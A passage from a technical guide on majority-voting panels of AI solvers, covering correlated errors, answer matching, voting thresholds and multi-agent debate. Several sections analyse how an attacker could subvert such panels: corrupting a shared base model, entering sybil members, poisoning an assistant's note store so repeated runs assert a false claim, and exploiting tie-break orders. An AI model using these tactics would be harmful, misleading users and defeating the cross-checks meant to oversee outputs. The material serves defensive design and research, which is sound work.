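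The damage was greatest on TextVQA, where models have to read text in pictures. Two models were right less than half the time on this benchmark, and one of them was the only member of its family, so that family's vote was only as accurate as the model. A milder correction avoided this damage by cutting the weight of each Qwen2.5-VL model to about half that of a model that was the only one from its family, and by giving more weight to families with a strong member. It beat the ordinary weighted vote on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

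The last row of the table is more useful for choosing members. A vote among eight models, one from each family, scored within 0.1 points of a vote among all 17 on VQAv2 and matched it on GQA, using less than half as many queries. It scored 0.7 points lower on TextVQA because it left out the extra Qwen2.5-VL models, which were good at reading text.

Bugaud's experiments had no attacker, but we can work out how grouping affects an attack by counting votes. If somebody has altered the base model behind all five Qwen2.5-VL models, they control 5 of 17 votes under a plain count, but only 1 of 8 when each family gets an equal vote. However, an attacker who controls a model with no relatives gains from grouping, going from 1 vote in 17 to 1 in 8. If anyone can add models to the panel, an attacker can also enter several copies under different family names, so the builder should check a family's origins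 rather than rely on its label.

### Noise that reaches every voter

Some shared errors come from the question rather than the solvers. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested this with typing noise in mathematics questions. The study used six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 3 lines, on four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, MultiArith and the mathematics part of MMLU). Each panel was 1 to 25 answers sampled from a single model.

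Three of the five kinds of noise inserted random punctuation, at rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. The fourth, R²ATA, put typing errors into the words that matter most for the answer. The fifth, WikiTypo, replaced words with misspellings that people had made on Wikipedia.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, taking ten votes instead of one raised accuracy from 0.688 to 0.789 on clean questions and from 0.606 to 0.702 on questions with WikiTypo noise. Ten votes on misspelt questions were therefore slightly more accurate than a single answer on clean ones. But the extra votes did not reduce the accuracy lost to noise, which the table shows in percentage points.

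| Noise | 1 answer | 5 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, 10% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Punctuation, 30% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Punctuation, 50% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| R²ATA | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| WikiTypo | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

Alavi and colleagues write that five to ten votes largely neutralise punctuation noise. This may be true for some models and the easier benchmarks, but on average the gap widened slightly for every kind of noise.

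In one example, a GSM8K question is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins "with four", and sells the rest at two dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars. The noise changed "with four" to "Width four". The model took this to mean four muffins, treated the number as irrelevant, and answered 26. Another run of the model would get the same damaged sentence and could easily make the same mistake.

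Sampling the model repeatedly averages out its random errors, but it can't restore information that the question has lost. Typos raise the shared-cause floor by turning some questions that each run usually gets right into ones it usually gets wrong. On those questions, more votes make the wrong result more certain. The same reasoning applies to a misleading hint or an attacker's instruction in the question.

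Different models might misread a damaged sentence in different ways, but Alavi and colleagues did not test mixed panels. They suggest cleaning up the text before it reaches the solvers. This addresses the cause directly, but makes every vote depend on the cleaning program.

### Separately written programs

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a vote is taken over the outputs. Engineers had hoped that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases.

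The individual programs were very reliable, and six never failed. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, and eight failed together on two of them. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The experiment covered one problem and student programmers, so the numbers may not carry over to other software, but it shows that separate development alone does not make failures independent. A panel can still gain from voting when its errors are partly shared.

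### Programs as panel members

A conventional program can add something that another language model cannot, because it works differently. A logic solver, for example, makes no errors in deduction, but its vote can still be wrong if the problem was badly translated into formal logic.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each question into a program for a logic solver. The model writes a plan in ordinary language and then turns it into a program, repeating this up to 20 times per question. The solver tests which answer options are consistent with each program. The system discards programs that permit no option, because they contradict themselves, and programs that permit several, because they are ambiguous. It then takes a majority vote over the rest.

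On AR-LSAT, a set of reasoning puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4 with 20 translations answered 45.1 per cent of questions correctly without the discarding step and 78.4 per cent with it. Without the discarding step, going from 10 translations to 20 added less than one percentage point. GPT-4 reasoning in ordinary language, without a solver, scored 35.1 per cent.

The vote itself contributed little to this improvement. With one translation, the system had a usable answer for 43.3 per cent of questions, and 84.1 per cent of those answers were correct. With 20 translations, the figures were 91.7 and 85.5 per cent. More attempts mainly raised the chance that at least one translation would pass the solver's checks. A translation can pass and still misstate the puzzle. Because one model writes all the translations, Ni and colleagues accept that its systematic errors may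 persist.

The advantage also depends on the model. With ten translations, the method raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83.0 to 93.8 per cent, but Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.4 per cent with the solver and 95.7 per cent without it. A logic solver therefore helps a strong model less, at least on puzzles that the model already solves.

There is no known test of a mixed panel under attack, and Ni and colleagues' figures come from ordinary benchmark questions. An attacker who corrupts a language model on the panel can't change how the logic solver deduces. But if the same model also translates the question for the solver, the attacker controls the solver's vote as well. An instruction hidden in the question could also affect that vote through the translator. A program that takes its numbers straight from a database avoids both problems, but because it is deterministic, an attacker who knows of a fault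 can make it fail every time by supplying the input that triggers the fault.

### Measuring error correlation before choosing members

Company names, family names and methods of construction are imperfect guides to which solvers fail together. On verifiable tasks, a builder can directly measure which ones do.

1. **Collect questions with known answers.** They should resemble the questions that the panel will face, including the difficult ones. Split them at random into a set for choosing members and a set for the final check. Only questions that solvers get wrong carry information about shared errors, so a few hundred may be too few for strong solvers. With 305 questions, Manrique and colleagues could not reliably separate three models that scored between 0.856 and 0.869.

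2. **Run every candidate separately and keep the answers themselves.** A record of right and wrong is not enough, because two solvers that give different wrong answers do less harm than two that give the same one. Check the questions that nearly everyone misses, and remove any with a faulty answer key or missing material.

3. **Calculate the error correlation for each pair.** If solvers *i* and *j* have error rates *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ, and both are wrong on a share *b* of the questions, then

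$$r_{ij}=\frac{b-e_i e_j}{\sqrt{e_i(1-e_i)\,e_j(1-e_j)}}.$$

If two solvers each miss 30 of 300 questions and their errors are independent, they would both miss about three of the same questions, which gives *r* = 0. If they both miss 12 of the same questions, the fraction missed by both is *b* = 0.04, and *r* = (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.33. It is also useful to record how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

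4. **Add members one at a time.** Start with the most accurate solver, then at each step add the candidate that most improves the vote of the panel so far. An even-sized panel can tie, so it may be easier to add two at a time. Turkmen and colleagues prove that simply taking the most accurate solvers is the best choice if errors are independent, but not in general if they are correlated. They give an example from a medical benchmark in which four models averaging 72 per cent answered correctly, while a group averaging 81 per cent failed because nearly all the GPT models in it made the same mistake. Their own method adds the model that supplies the most new information about the correct answer, and they report that it beat selection by accuracy on three benchmarks. It combines the answers with a rule that knows the pattern of errors, however, so a plain vote may gain less.

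5. **Look for common points of attack.** Error correlation on ordinary questions does not reveal that two solvers run on the same servers, descend from the same base model or rely on the same translator. For each such connection, count the members that one break-in would reach. By the margin rule, a group of two is enough to overturn a typical margin of three.

6. **Test the chosen panel on the second set.** Fifteen candidates allow 3,003 different panels of five, and the one that did best on the first set probably owes part of its score to luck. Compare the panel with its best member, and note the share of questions on which most members are wrong, since adding similar solvers will not repair those. Then repeat the test with misspelt or reworded questions, because solvers that fail separately on clean text may fail together on damaged text. A supplier's update can change the errors too,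 so the measurement needs repeating whenever a member changes.

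## Matching answers and setting the winning threshold

Suppose five solvers must find the probability that a fair die shows an even number. Three honest solvers return the correct answer as "1/2", "0.5" and "one half", and two corrupted solvers both return "1/3". A program that compares the answers character by character counts two votes for "1/3" and one for each of the others, so "1/3" wins.

The margin rule assumes a correct vote count. To count the votes and choose a winner, a program has to extract the final answer from each response, convert it to a standard form, group equal answers, deal with blanks and ties, and apply a threshold. A mistake at any step can let a minority win.

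### Extracting the final answer

A language model usually gives its answer after some reasoning, and a common extraction rule takes the last number in the text. Suppose five solvers answer "0.5", "1/2", "one half", "1/3" and "1/3". A crude version of the rule reads "0.5" correctly, but it turns "1/2" into 2 and finds nothing in "one half". It also turns both "1/3" answers into 3, so 3 wins with two votes even though three solvers agreed on one half.

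Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the extraction rule affects accuracy. He saved the responses of one model, Qwen3-8B, to 1,319 GSM8K questions and scored the same text with three rules. Accuracy was 90.37 per cent when taking the last number, 87.87 per cent when taking the number after a fixed marker, and 54.59 per cent with a looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs.

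Verma scored single responses rather than votes, but a panel normally uses one extractor for all its members, so a faulty extraction rule can spoil several honest votes in the same way. It is safer to ask every solver to give its answer in a fixed place and format, such as a fraction in lowest terms, and to treat any other response as blank.

### Standard form and grouping

The program next has to recognise that "1/2", "0.5" and "one half" are the same number. If it doesn't, it splits the honest vote, and a smaller group that writes its answer consistently can win. If it merges answers that are actually different, it counts votes for other answers towards a wrong one.

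Most of the evidence on matching answers comes from programs that compare a model's answer with a known solution. Grouping votes also requires judging whether two answers are equal, although the error rates may differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a problem whose solution was 448/15625. A rule-based checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, although the two numbers are exactly equal. On 500 mathematics problems, that checker wrongly rejected 10.4 per cent of the answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model doing the same job wrongly rejected 16.2 per cent and wrongly accepted 33.6 per cent.

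Rules tend to split votes for the same answer, while a language model may also merge votes for different answers. Small differences in notation can cause a rule to treat equivalent answers as different. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases such as "2 x" against "2x", and "+∞" against "∞". According to *General-Reasoner* (2025), rules fail most often on lists and text, and can also fail when a solver writes out a multiple-choice option instead of giving its letter.

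The settings matter as much as the method. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same correct rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so a panel using it could count 12,345 and 12,346 as the same answer.

A builder can test for both errors without running a language model. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes rewriting a known answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, so that every rejection is an error. If the builder instead changes the meaning on purpose, every acceptance is an error.

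*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a practical sequence: extract the answer, parse it, try a direct match, and only then test for mathematical equivalence. It also warns that parsing can alter an expression, so the original text is worth keeping.

If the program treats rounded answers within 0.01 of each other as equal, 0.49 matches 0.50 and 0.50 matches 0.51, but 0.49 doesn't match 0.51. The groups then depend on the order in which the program compares answers, and an attacker could submit a value that joins two groups. Requiring exact fractions or a fixed number of decimal places avoids both problems.

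### The consistent minority effect

Vote splitting is worst when solvers answer in sentences. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) defines the *consistent minority effect* as occurring when the attacker wins a vote over strings even though fewer than half of the runs are corrupted. This happens because the corrupted runs repeat one specific claim in similar words, while the honest runs each phrase their answer differently.

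Sharma tested this on a simulated company assistant that answered staff questions from stored notes. There were 15 scenarios, each with a correct answer and a false one that the attacker wanted. The store held ten genuine notes, and the attacker, a legitimate user, added one false note. For each question, the system ran Claude Haiku 4.5 five times, each time with a random five of the eleven notes. A second call to the model labelled each response "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the system took the most common label.

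Without the relevant note, an honest run may return some version of "I don't know", which can be worded in many ways. In Sharma's illustration, if the system counts matching wordings, two corrupted runs with the same wording beat three honest runs with different wordings. If it counts labels, the three honest runs are all labelled "neither" and win three to two, so the user gets no answer rather than a false one.

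The attack succeeded in 93.3 per cent of cases under string counting, in a single pass through the 15 scenarios. It succeeded in 37.8 per cent of 450 trials under grouped labels (95 per cent confidence interval 33.4 to 42.3). Sharma did not repeat string counting on the larger sample, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is clearer that grouping helped, because both methods counted the same responses in the single pass and grouping changed the result in 12 of the 15 scenarios.

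Grouping can't help when most runs are corrupted. Each run has a 5 in 11 chance of drawing the false note, so at least three of the five runs draw it 41.5 per cent of the time, which accounts for most of the attack's remaining successes. With 20 notes in the store instead of 11, the chance of a corrupted majority falls to 10.4 per cent, and the attack succeeded in 8.0 per cent of another 450 trials.

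Using the label "malicious" also requires knowing which claim is false. A builder who doesn't know this can still group responses by what they assert, but then depends on the model that does the grouping. Two Claude models agreed on 97.6 per cent of 84 labels, but no human checked the labels, and related models may make the same mistakes.

### Blanks and ties

A solver that reaches its limit on tokens (words or pieces of words) before finishing gives no answer. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens per GSM8K response, 59.2 per cent of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55 per cent. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.2 per cent hit the limit and accuracy was 93.18 per cent. A tight limit favours an attacker, because a corrupted solver can always finish by skipping the reasoning.

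If the threshold is a majority of the votes cast, and all three honest solvers in the die example hit the limit, "1/3" wins by two votes to none. The threshold should instead depend on the size of the panel. If an answer needs three votes from the panel of five, two are not enough, and the panel returns no result.

Counting an unreadable answer as a vote is also risky. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes to approve or reject an item and counted unreadable ones as rejections. They later reviewed the 1,149 unreadable votes and could interpret 150, of which 149 were approvals. These errors were too few to change the overall findings much, but a single one can decide the result in a panel of five.

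A fixed tie-break order can give the result to a minority of the honest agents. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) had panels of ten agents decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two corrupted agents also voted "support", which tied the vote, and "support" won because it came first in the published tie-break order. Without that order, the attackers would have needed a third vote.

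The corrupted agents had not seen the honest votes, so this tie was partly luck. However, an attacker who knows the order can aim for a tie. Choosing the answer that arrived first is no better, since a solver that does no work can answer quickly. The safest response to a tie is to return no result.

### What one bad participant can do under each threshold

The table compares four rules for a panel of five with one corrupted solver and several possible answers. Ties give no result.

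| Rule | Can it change the answer? | Can it block an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes, if the honest votes are tied two to two | Yes, if the leading answer is one honest vote ahead |
| Strict majority, three of five | Yes, if the honest votes are tied two to two | Yes, if the leading answer has only two honest votes |
| Margin of at least two | No, it cannot defeat or break a tie with the honest solvers' leading answer | Yes, if that answer is at most two honest votes ahead |
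| Unanimity | No | Always |

Under the last two rules, a corrupted solver can still help an honest solver's wrong answer win. If two honest solvers return 308 and the other two return different answers, the corrupted solver can cast a third vote for 308 and give it the required margin. Under unanimity, all four honest solvers would have to make the same mistake.

A stricter rule turns some wrong answers into missing ones, because it withholds close results. The next table assumes two possible answers, honest solvers that are each independently right with probability 0.8, and an attacker that always votes for the wrong answer. With only two answers, plurality and strict majority are the same rule. With five votes, the margin is always odd, so a required margin of two is in practice three.

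| Rule | Attackers | Right | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality or strict majority | 0 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Plurality or strict majority | 1 | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Margin of at least two | 0 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| Margin of at least two | 1 | 41.0% | 2.7% | 56.3% |
| Unanimity | 0 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

With one attacker, the margin requirement withholds 15.4 percentage points of wrong results and 41.0 points of right ones. This is worthwhile if a missing answer only means asking a person, but not if the panel has to act at once. The requirement also gives the attacker an easy way to stop the panel from working.

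### Required margins in an experiment

Xu and colleagues tested margin requirements on 50 climate claims, using ten GPT-4o mini agents, two of them corrupted. To win, a verdict needed at least five votes as well as the required margin. The corrupted agents voted without seeing the honest agents' answers in one condition and read those answers first in the other. A result counts as wrong here if it differs from the most common verdict among the honest agents.

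| Margin required | Results returned, attackers vote blind | Wrong | Results returned, attackers read first | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 2 | 86% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 72% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

The single wrong result was the tie described above. Requiring a margin of one vote removed it without withholding any other results. Only a margin of three guarantees that two attackers have not changed the winner, because an answer three votes ahead still leads after losing two corrupted votes. Raising the margin from one to three withheld another 8 results in the first condition and 14 in the second, none of them wrong by this measure.

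The guarantee therefore required a lot of resources and prevented no further errors in this sample. But the sample was small, and Xu and colleagues note that zero errors in 50 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.8 per cent. A margin also doesn't prevent mistakes that honest agents share. On 14 of the 50 claims, the honest agents' most common verdict differed from the dataset's label.

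When the system returns no result, it records the reason, such as too few votes or too small a margin. An operator can use these records to investigate a panel that fails to produce a result unusually often.

### When the two kinds of error have different costs

Many panels only decide whether to accept something, such as a program or a worked solution. Accepting a bad item may cost far more than rejecting a good one. Li and Hai compare all the thresholds from one approval to unanimity by their expected loss,

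$$R = P(\text{reject}\mid\text{good}) + \kappa\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{bad}),$$

where *κ* is the odds that an item is bad multiplied by the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. If the two kinds of item are equally common and a false acceptance costs ten times as much, *κ* is 10. If only one item in eleven is bad, the same costs give a *κ* of 1.

Take five independent solvers that approve a good item with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2.

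| Approvals required | Good items rejected | Bad items accepted | Loss, *κ* = 1 | Loss, *κ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.672 | 0.673 | 6.724 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.263 | 0.269 | 2.634 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.007 | 0.269 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.676 |

The best threshold is three approvals when *κ* is 1 and four when *κ* is 10. It falls to two when *κ* is 0.1, because false rejections then matter more.

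Li and Hai tested this with 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items and measured losses on the other half, for panels of three to nine models and values of *κ* from 0.25 to 4. On their scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold to minimise expected loss, assuming independent errors, reduced it to 52.50, and allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77.

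About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, which needs only the members' error rates and an estimate of *κ*. Panels of repeated samples from one model gained just 2 per cent, because the samples nearly always voted alike. The models gave one-word verdicts, so panels that reason in writing first may behave differently.

Correlated errors can also make unanimity misleading. If solvers err mostly independently on good items, at least one will often reject a good item by mistake. But a bad item that misleads any of them may mislead them all. Li and Hai show that in such a nine-member panel, nine approvals can be weaker evidence of quality than eight.

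Their experiments had no attacker, but a corrupted solver that always approves reduces by one the number of approvals needed from honest solvers. In the five-solver example, replacing one honest solver with such an attacker raises the share of bad items accepted from 5.8 to 18.1 per cent when three approvals are enough. Requiring four approvals lowers this share to 2.7 per cent, but the panel then rejects 18.1 per cent of good items even though the attacker approves them all. If the attacker always rejects instead, the panel rejects 59.0 per cent of good items at that threshold.

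## Deciding whether solvers may see one another's answers

When a panel splits three to two, the builder can accept the result, withhold it, or show the solvers one another's answers and let them vote again. Seeing the other answers may help a solver that dropped a carry notice its mistake, but it may also lead a solver with the correct answer to give it up because others disagree. Both can happen when every solver is honest, and an attacker who joins the exchange can do further harm.

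### Debate step by step

Researchers call this exchange *multi-agent debate*. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Each solver answers the question alone.
2. Each solver reads the answers from the previous round, often with the reasoning behind them.
3. Each solver keeps or revises its own answer.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes a majority vote over the final answers.

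Suppose three of five solvers correctly compute 17 × 24 as 408 and the other two return 308. The vote would choose 408 by three to two. If the solvers can see one another's answers, a sycophantic solver among the three may switch to 308, which would then win three to two. If that solver had crashed instead, the vote would have been tied, because 408 would have lost a vote without 308 gaining one. In a second round, the two remaining correct solvers would see a majority against them and might switch too.

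A correction also counts twice, because a solver that moves from 308 to 408 takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Whether debate helps therefore depends on how often each kind of switch happens. If a share *p* of the solvers is correct, a correct solver abandons its answer with probability *v*, and a wrong solver finds the correct answer with probability *r*, the expected share of correct solvers after one round is

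$$p(1-v) + (1-p)\,r.$$

This is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pv*. With *p* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.1, *r* must exceed 0.15. With *p* = 0.9 and the same *v*, *r* must exceed 0.9, because a panel that is usually right has few mistakes to correct and many correct answers to lose.

### Why debate might add nothing to the vote

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li model a solver's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The solver picks each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appeared.

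Suppose five solvers each start with a weight of three on the correct answer, 408, and two on 308, so each returns 408 with probability 0.6. Each solver then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one to the weight of an answer each time it appears. On average, three of the answers are 408, so the weights become six and four and the probability stays at 0.6. If four are 408, the probability rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. These changes cancel out on average, so the probability is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

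In this example, the exchange makes the vote slightly less accurate. A majority vote of five independent solvers, each right with probability 0.6, is correct with probability 0.683. After one exchange, that probability falls to 0.667, averaged over all possible first rounds. Each solver is still right 60 per cent of the time, but all five have read the same answers, so an unusually good or bad first round shifts them all in the same direction.

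The result depends on a symmetry condition that each solver's belief equals the average belief of the solvers it reads. A solver's expected accuracy rises if it reads stronger solvers and falls if it reads weaker ones. The model also gives every answer the same weight, however good the reasoning behind it.

### Why debate might improve on the vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) start from different assumptions and reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, a hidden concept determines how solvers respond to a question. A solver treats the other responses as evidence about that concept and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so a response that fits one concept much better than the others can outweigh several that fit none very well. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares these assumptions with those of *Debate or Vote*.

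Hu and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions and some technical conditions, debate is more likely to end in the correct answer than a vote over the first answers. The first assumption is that, once the concept is fixed, each response is independent of the earlier discussion. The second is that at least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than it fits any false one.

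To see the difference, take a solver with a weight of two on 408 and three on 308. It reads three bare answers of 308 and one answer of 408 with clear working. In the counting model, the weights become three and six, so the solver returns 408 with probability one third. Now suppose the solver updates by Bayes' rule. It judges each bare answer to be twice as likely if 308 is correct, and the clear working to be 100 times as likely if 408 is correct. The odds for 408 become

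$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2^3}\times 100 \approx 8.3,$$

which is a probability of about 0.89.

The two results are compatible. The dispute is over whether real solvers can recognise a correct answer when they read one or mostly follow the majority.

### Whether solvers recognise a correct answer

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both views. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

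In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues chose the four answers that a solver would see:

| Correct answers among the four | Accuracy after reading them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Showing the solver one correct answer alongside three copies of a wrong one helped, as Hu and colleagues would predict, but the solver was still wrong 86 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose far more when the numbers of correct and wrong answers changed.

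In the ordinary exchanges, solvers showed some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared solvers whose first answers had similar support, counting wrong solvers only if at least one other solver was correct. After seeing the others' answers, wrong solvers moved to the correct answer 8.75 percentage points more often than correct solvers moved to a wrong one. But among solvers that were wrong and kept the same answer when reconsidering alone, 49.2 per cent had no correct answer to read, and only 11.3 per cent faced a correct majority.

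Seeing another solver's reasoning can make its wrong answer more convincing. In another test, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer in 64.4 per cent of 500 cases when it saw only the answer, and in 87.0 per cent when it also saw a plausible false explanation. The same explanations raised the rate from 20.0 to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4 to 54.4 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates should be lower on ordinary cases.

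### Debate compared with reconsidering alone

A debate gives each solver both a second attempt and new information. An experiment needs a control group that makes a second attempt without seeing the others' answers to show which of the two matters. The table shows Hao and colleagues' results over all 4,900 questions.

| Procedure | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
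| Vote over five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading answers only | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Debate with full reasoning and reconsidering alone each improved on the first vote by about one percentage point, but debate used 57 per cent more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

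Individual solvers did benefit from debate. On the questions where they had disagreed, their average accuracy was 42.17 per cent after reconsidering alone and 45.87 per cent after full debate. That is roughly 190 more correct votes among 5,200, but the extra votes produced no net gain in correct panel results. Extra correct votes improve the panel's result only when they make the correct answer win where it would otherwise have lost.

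The panel in this experiment had little diversity. The five copies gave the same first answer on nearly four fifths of the questions, and voting over them was only 1.1 points more accurate than using a single copy. Debate therefore had few disagreements to resolve. A panel of different models could gain or lose more from debate.

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful switches. They predicted which solvers were most likely to follow the others and gave those solvers an instruction meant to keep them independent. The instruction reduced both harmful and helpful switches, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A builder who can't tell which switches are mistakes may do better to keep solvers from seeing one another's answers.

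### Larger losses in smaller models

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested three small open models in panels of ten copies of the same model, over three rounds. The two benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which has grade-school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has difficult questions from subjects such as college physics and accounting.

In one control group, solvers reconsidered their answers alone, as in Hao and colleagues' experiment. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this self-correction. In another control group, solvers read reasoning from unrelated problems, which shows whether extra text is harmful in itself. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

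| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

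Self-correction beat debate in all six cases, although the differences for Llama were too small to be statistically significant. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Debate often did much better than a single answer, and on GSM-Hard it more than doubled Qwen's accuracy. But a builder who made only that comparison would credit sharing answers with an improvement that the solvers could have made separately.

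The largest loss was Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7 per cent and self-correction scored 48.3 per cent. A vote over the ten first answers would have scored 27.7 per cent, so the exchange lowered the panel's accuracy. In the final round, solvers with a correct answer abandoned it 70.0 per cent of the time, while those with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7 per cent of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in 56 of the 100 cases that self-correction solved and debate did not, a majority of the first answers had been correct.

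A limit on response length could cause such a gap if solvers write more after reading others' responses, and this happened on MMLU-Hard. With a limit of 350 tokens, 82.2 per cent of Ministral's final-round debate responses had no readable answer, which left fewer than two usable votes out of ten on average. Debate scored 40.7 per cent, against 67.0 for self-correction. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens gave the figures in the table and cut the gap from 26.3 points to 3.3.

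Missing answers cannot explain the gap of nearly 28 points on GSM-Hard, where the limit was also 350 tokens but at most 0.9 per cent of responses were unreadable. The limit may still have affected the quality of the reasoning, since a longer limit was tested only on MMLU-Hard.

Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the gap either. An average of 42.3 per cent of Ministral's solvers gave the most common answer after debating, compared with 55.2 per cent after self-correction. If they had simply followed the majority, they should have agreed more after debating. Solvers that read unrelated reasoning also did much worse than those that self-corrected, which suggests that much of the harm came from additional text confusing the model, whatever the text contained.

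Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard look more like conformity. After debate, 90.1 per cent of the solvers agreed on average, but the result was correct only 60.7 per cent of the time. After self-correction, average agreement was 81.7 per cent and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. A builder who withholds close results should therefore set the required margin using the solvers' separate answers, because debate can produce a large margin without making the answer more reliable.

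Showing each solver fewer answers did not reduce the loss in accuracy. Qwen solvers scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU-Hard whether each saw the answers of two others or nine. The models tested have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the losses may be different for current frontier models.

### Majority pressure in logic puzzles

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which every character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The solvers had to work out each character's role from their statements. Teams usually had three models of different strengths, which discussed one character at a time, revised their answers, and then voted on each character's role.

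Models that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97 per cent of the time. For models that began in a wrong majority, the results depended on ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its answer in 34.4 per cent of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 per cent, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 per cent in one team. Wu and colleagues found that these corrections were rare but contributed the most to the team's final accuracy. Although strong models need debate least, a panel that is mostly wrong needs some of them to benefit from debate.

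Even so, the puzzles are some of the best evidence for debate. The share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17.33 to 69.33 per cent with four characters, and from 3.33 to 36.00 per cent with eight. Some of this improvement may have come from having a supervisor, such as GPT-5, break ties in the final vote. But tie-breaking cannot explain why the average accuracy of the individual models also rose, from 35.33 to 77.11 per cent on the smallest puzzles.

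The experiment had no control group that reconsidered alone, so it is hard to say how much the models learned from one another. Going through the characters one at a time may itself have helped them. There is still good reason to expect debate to work on such puzzles, because if one solver points out that two roles contradict each other, the others can check the claim directly. This gives a correct argument an advantage that it lacks on a question of fact.

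### Tasks and decision rules where exchange helped

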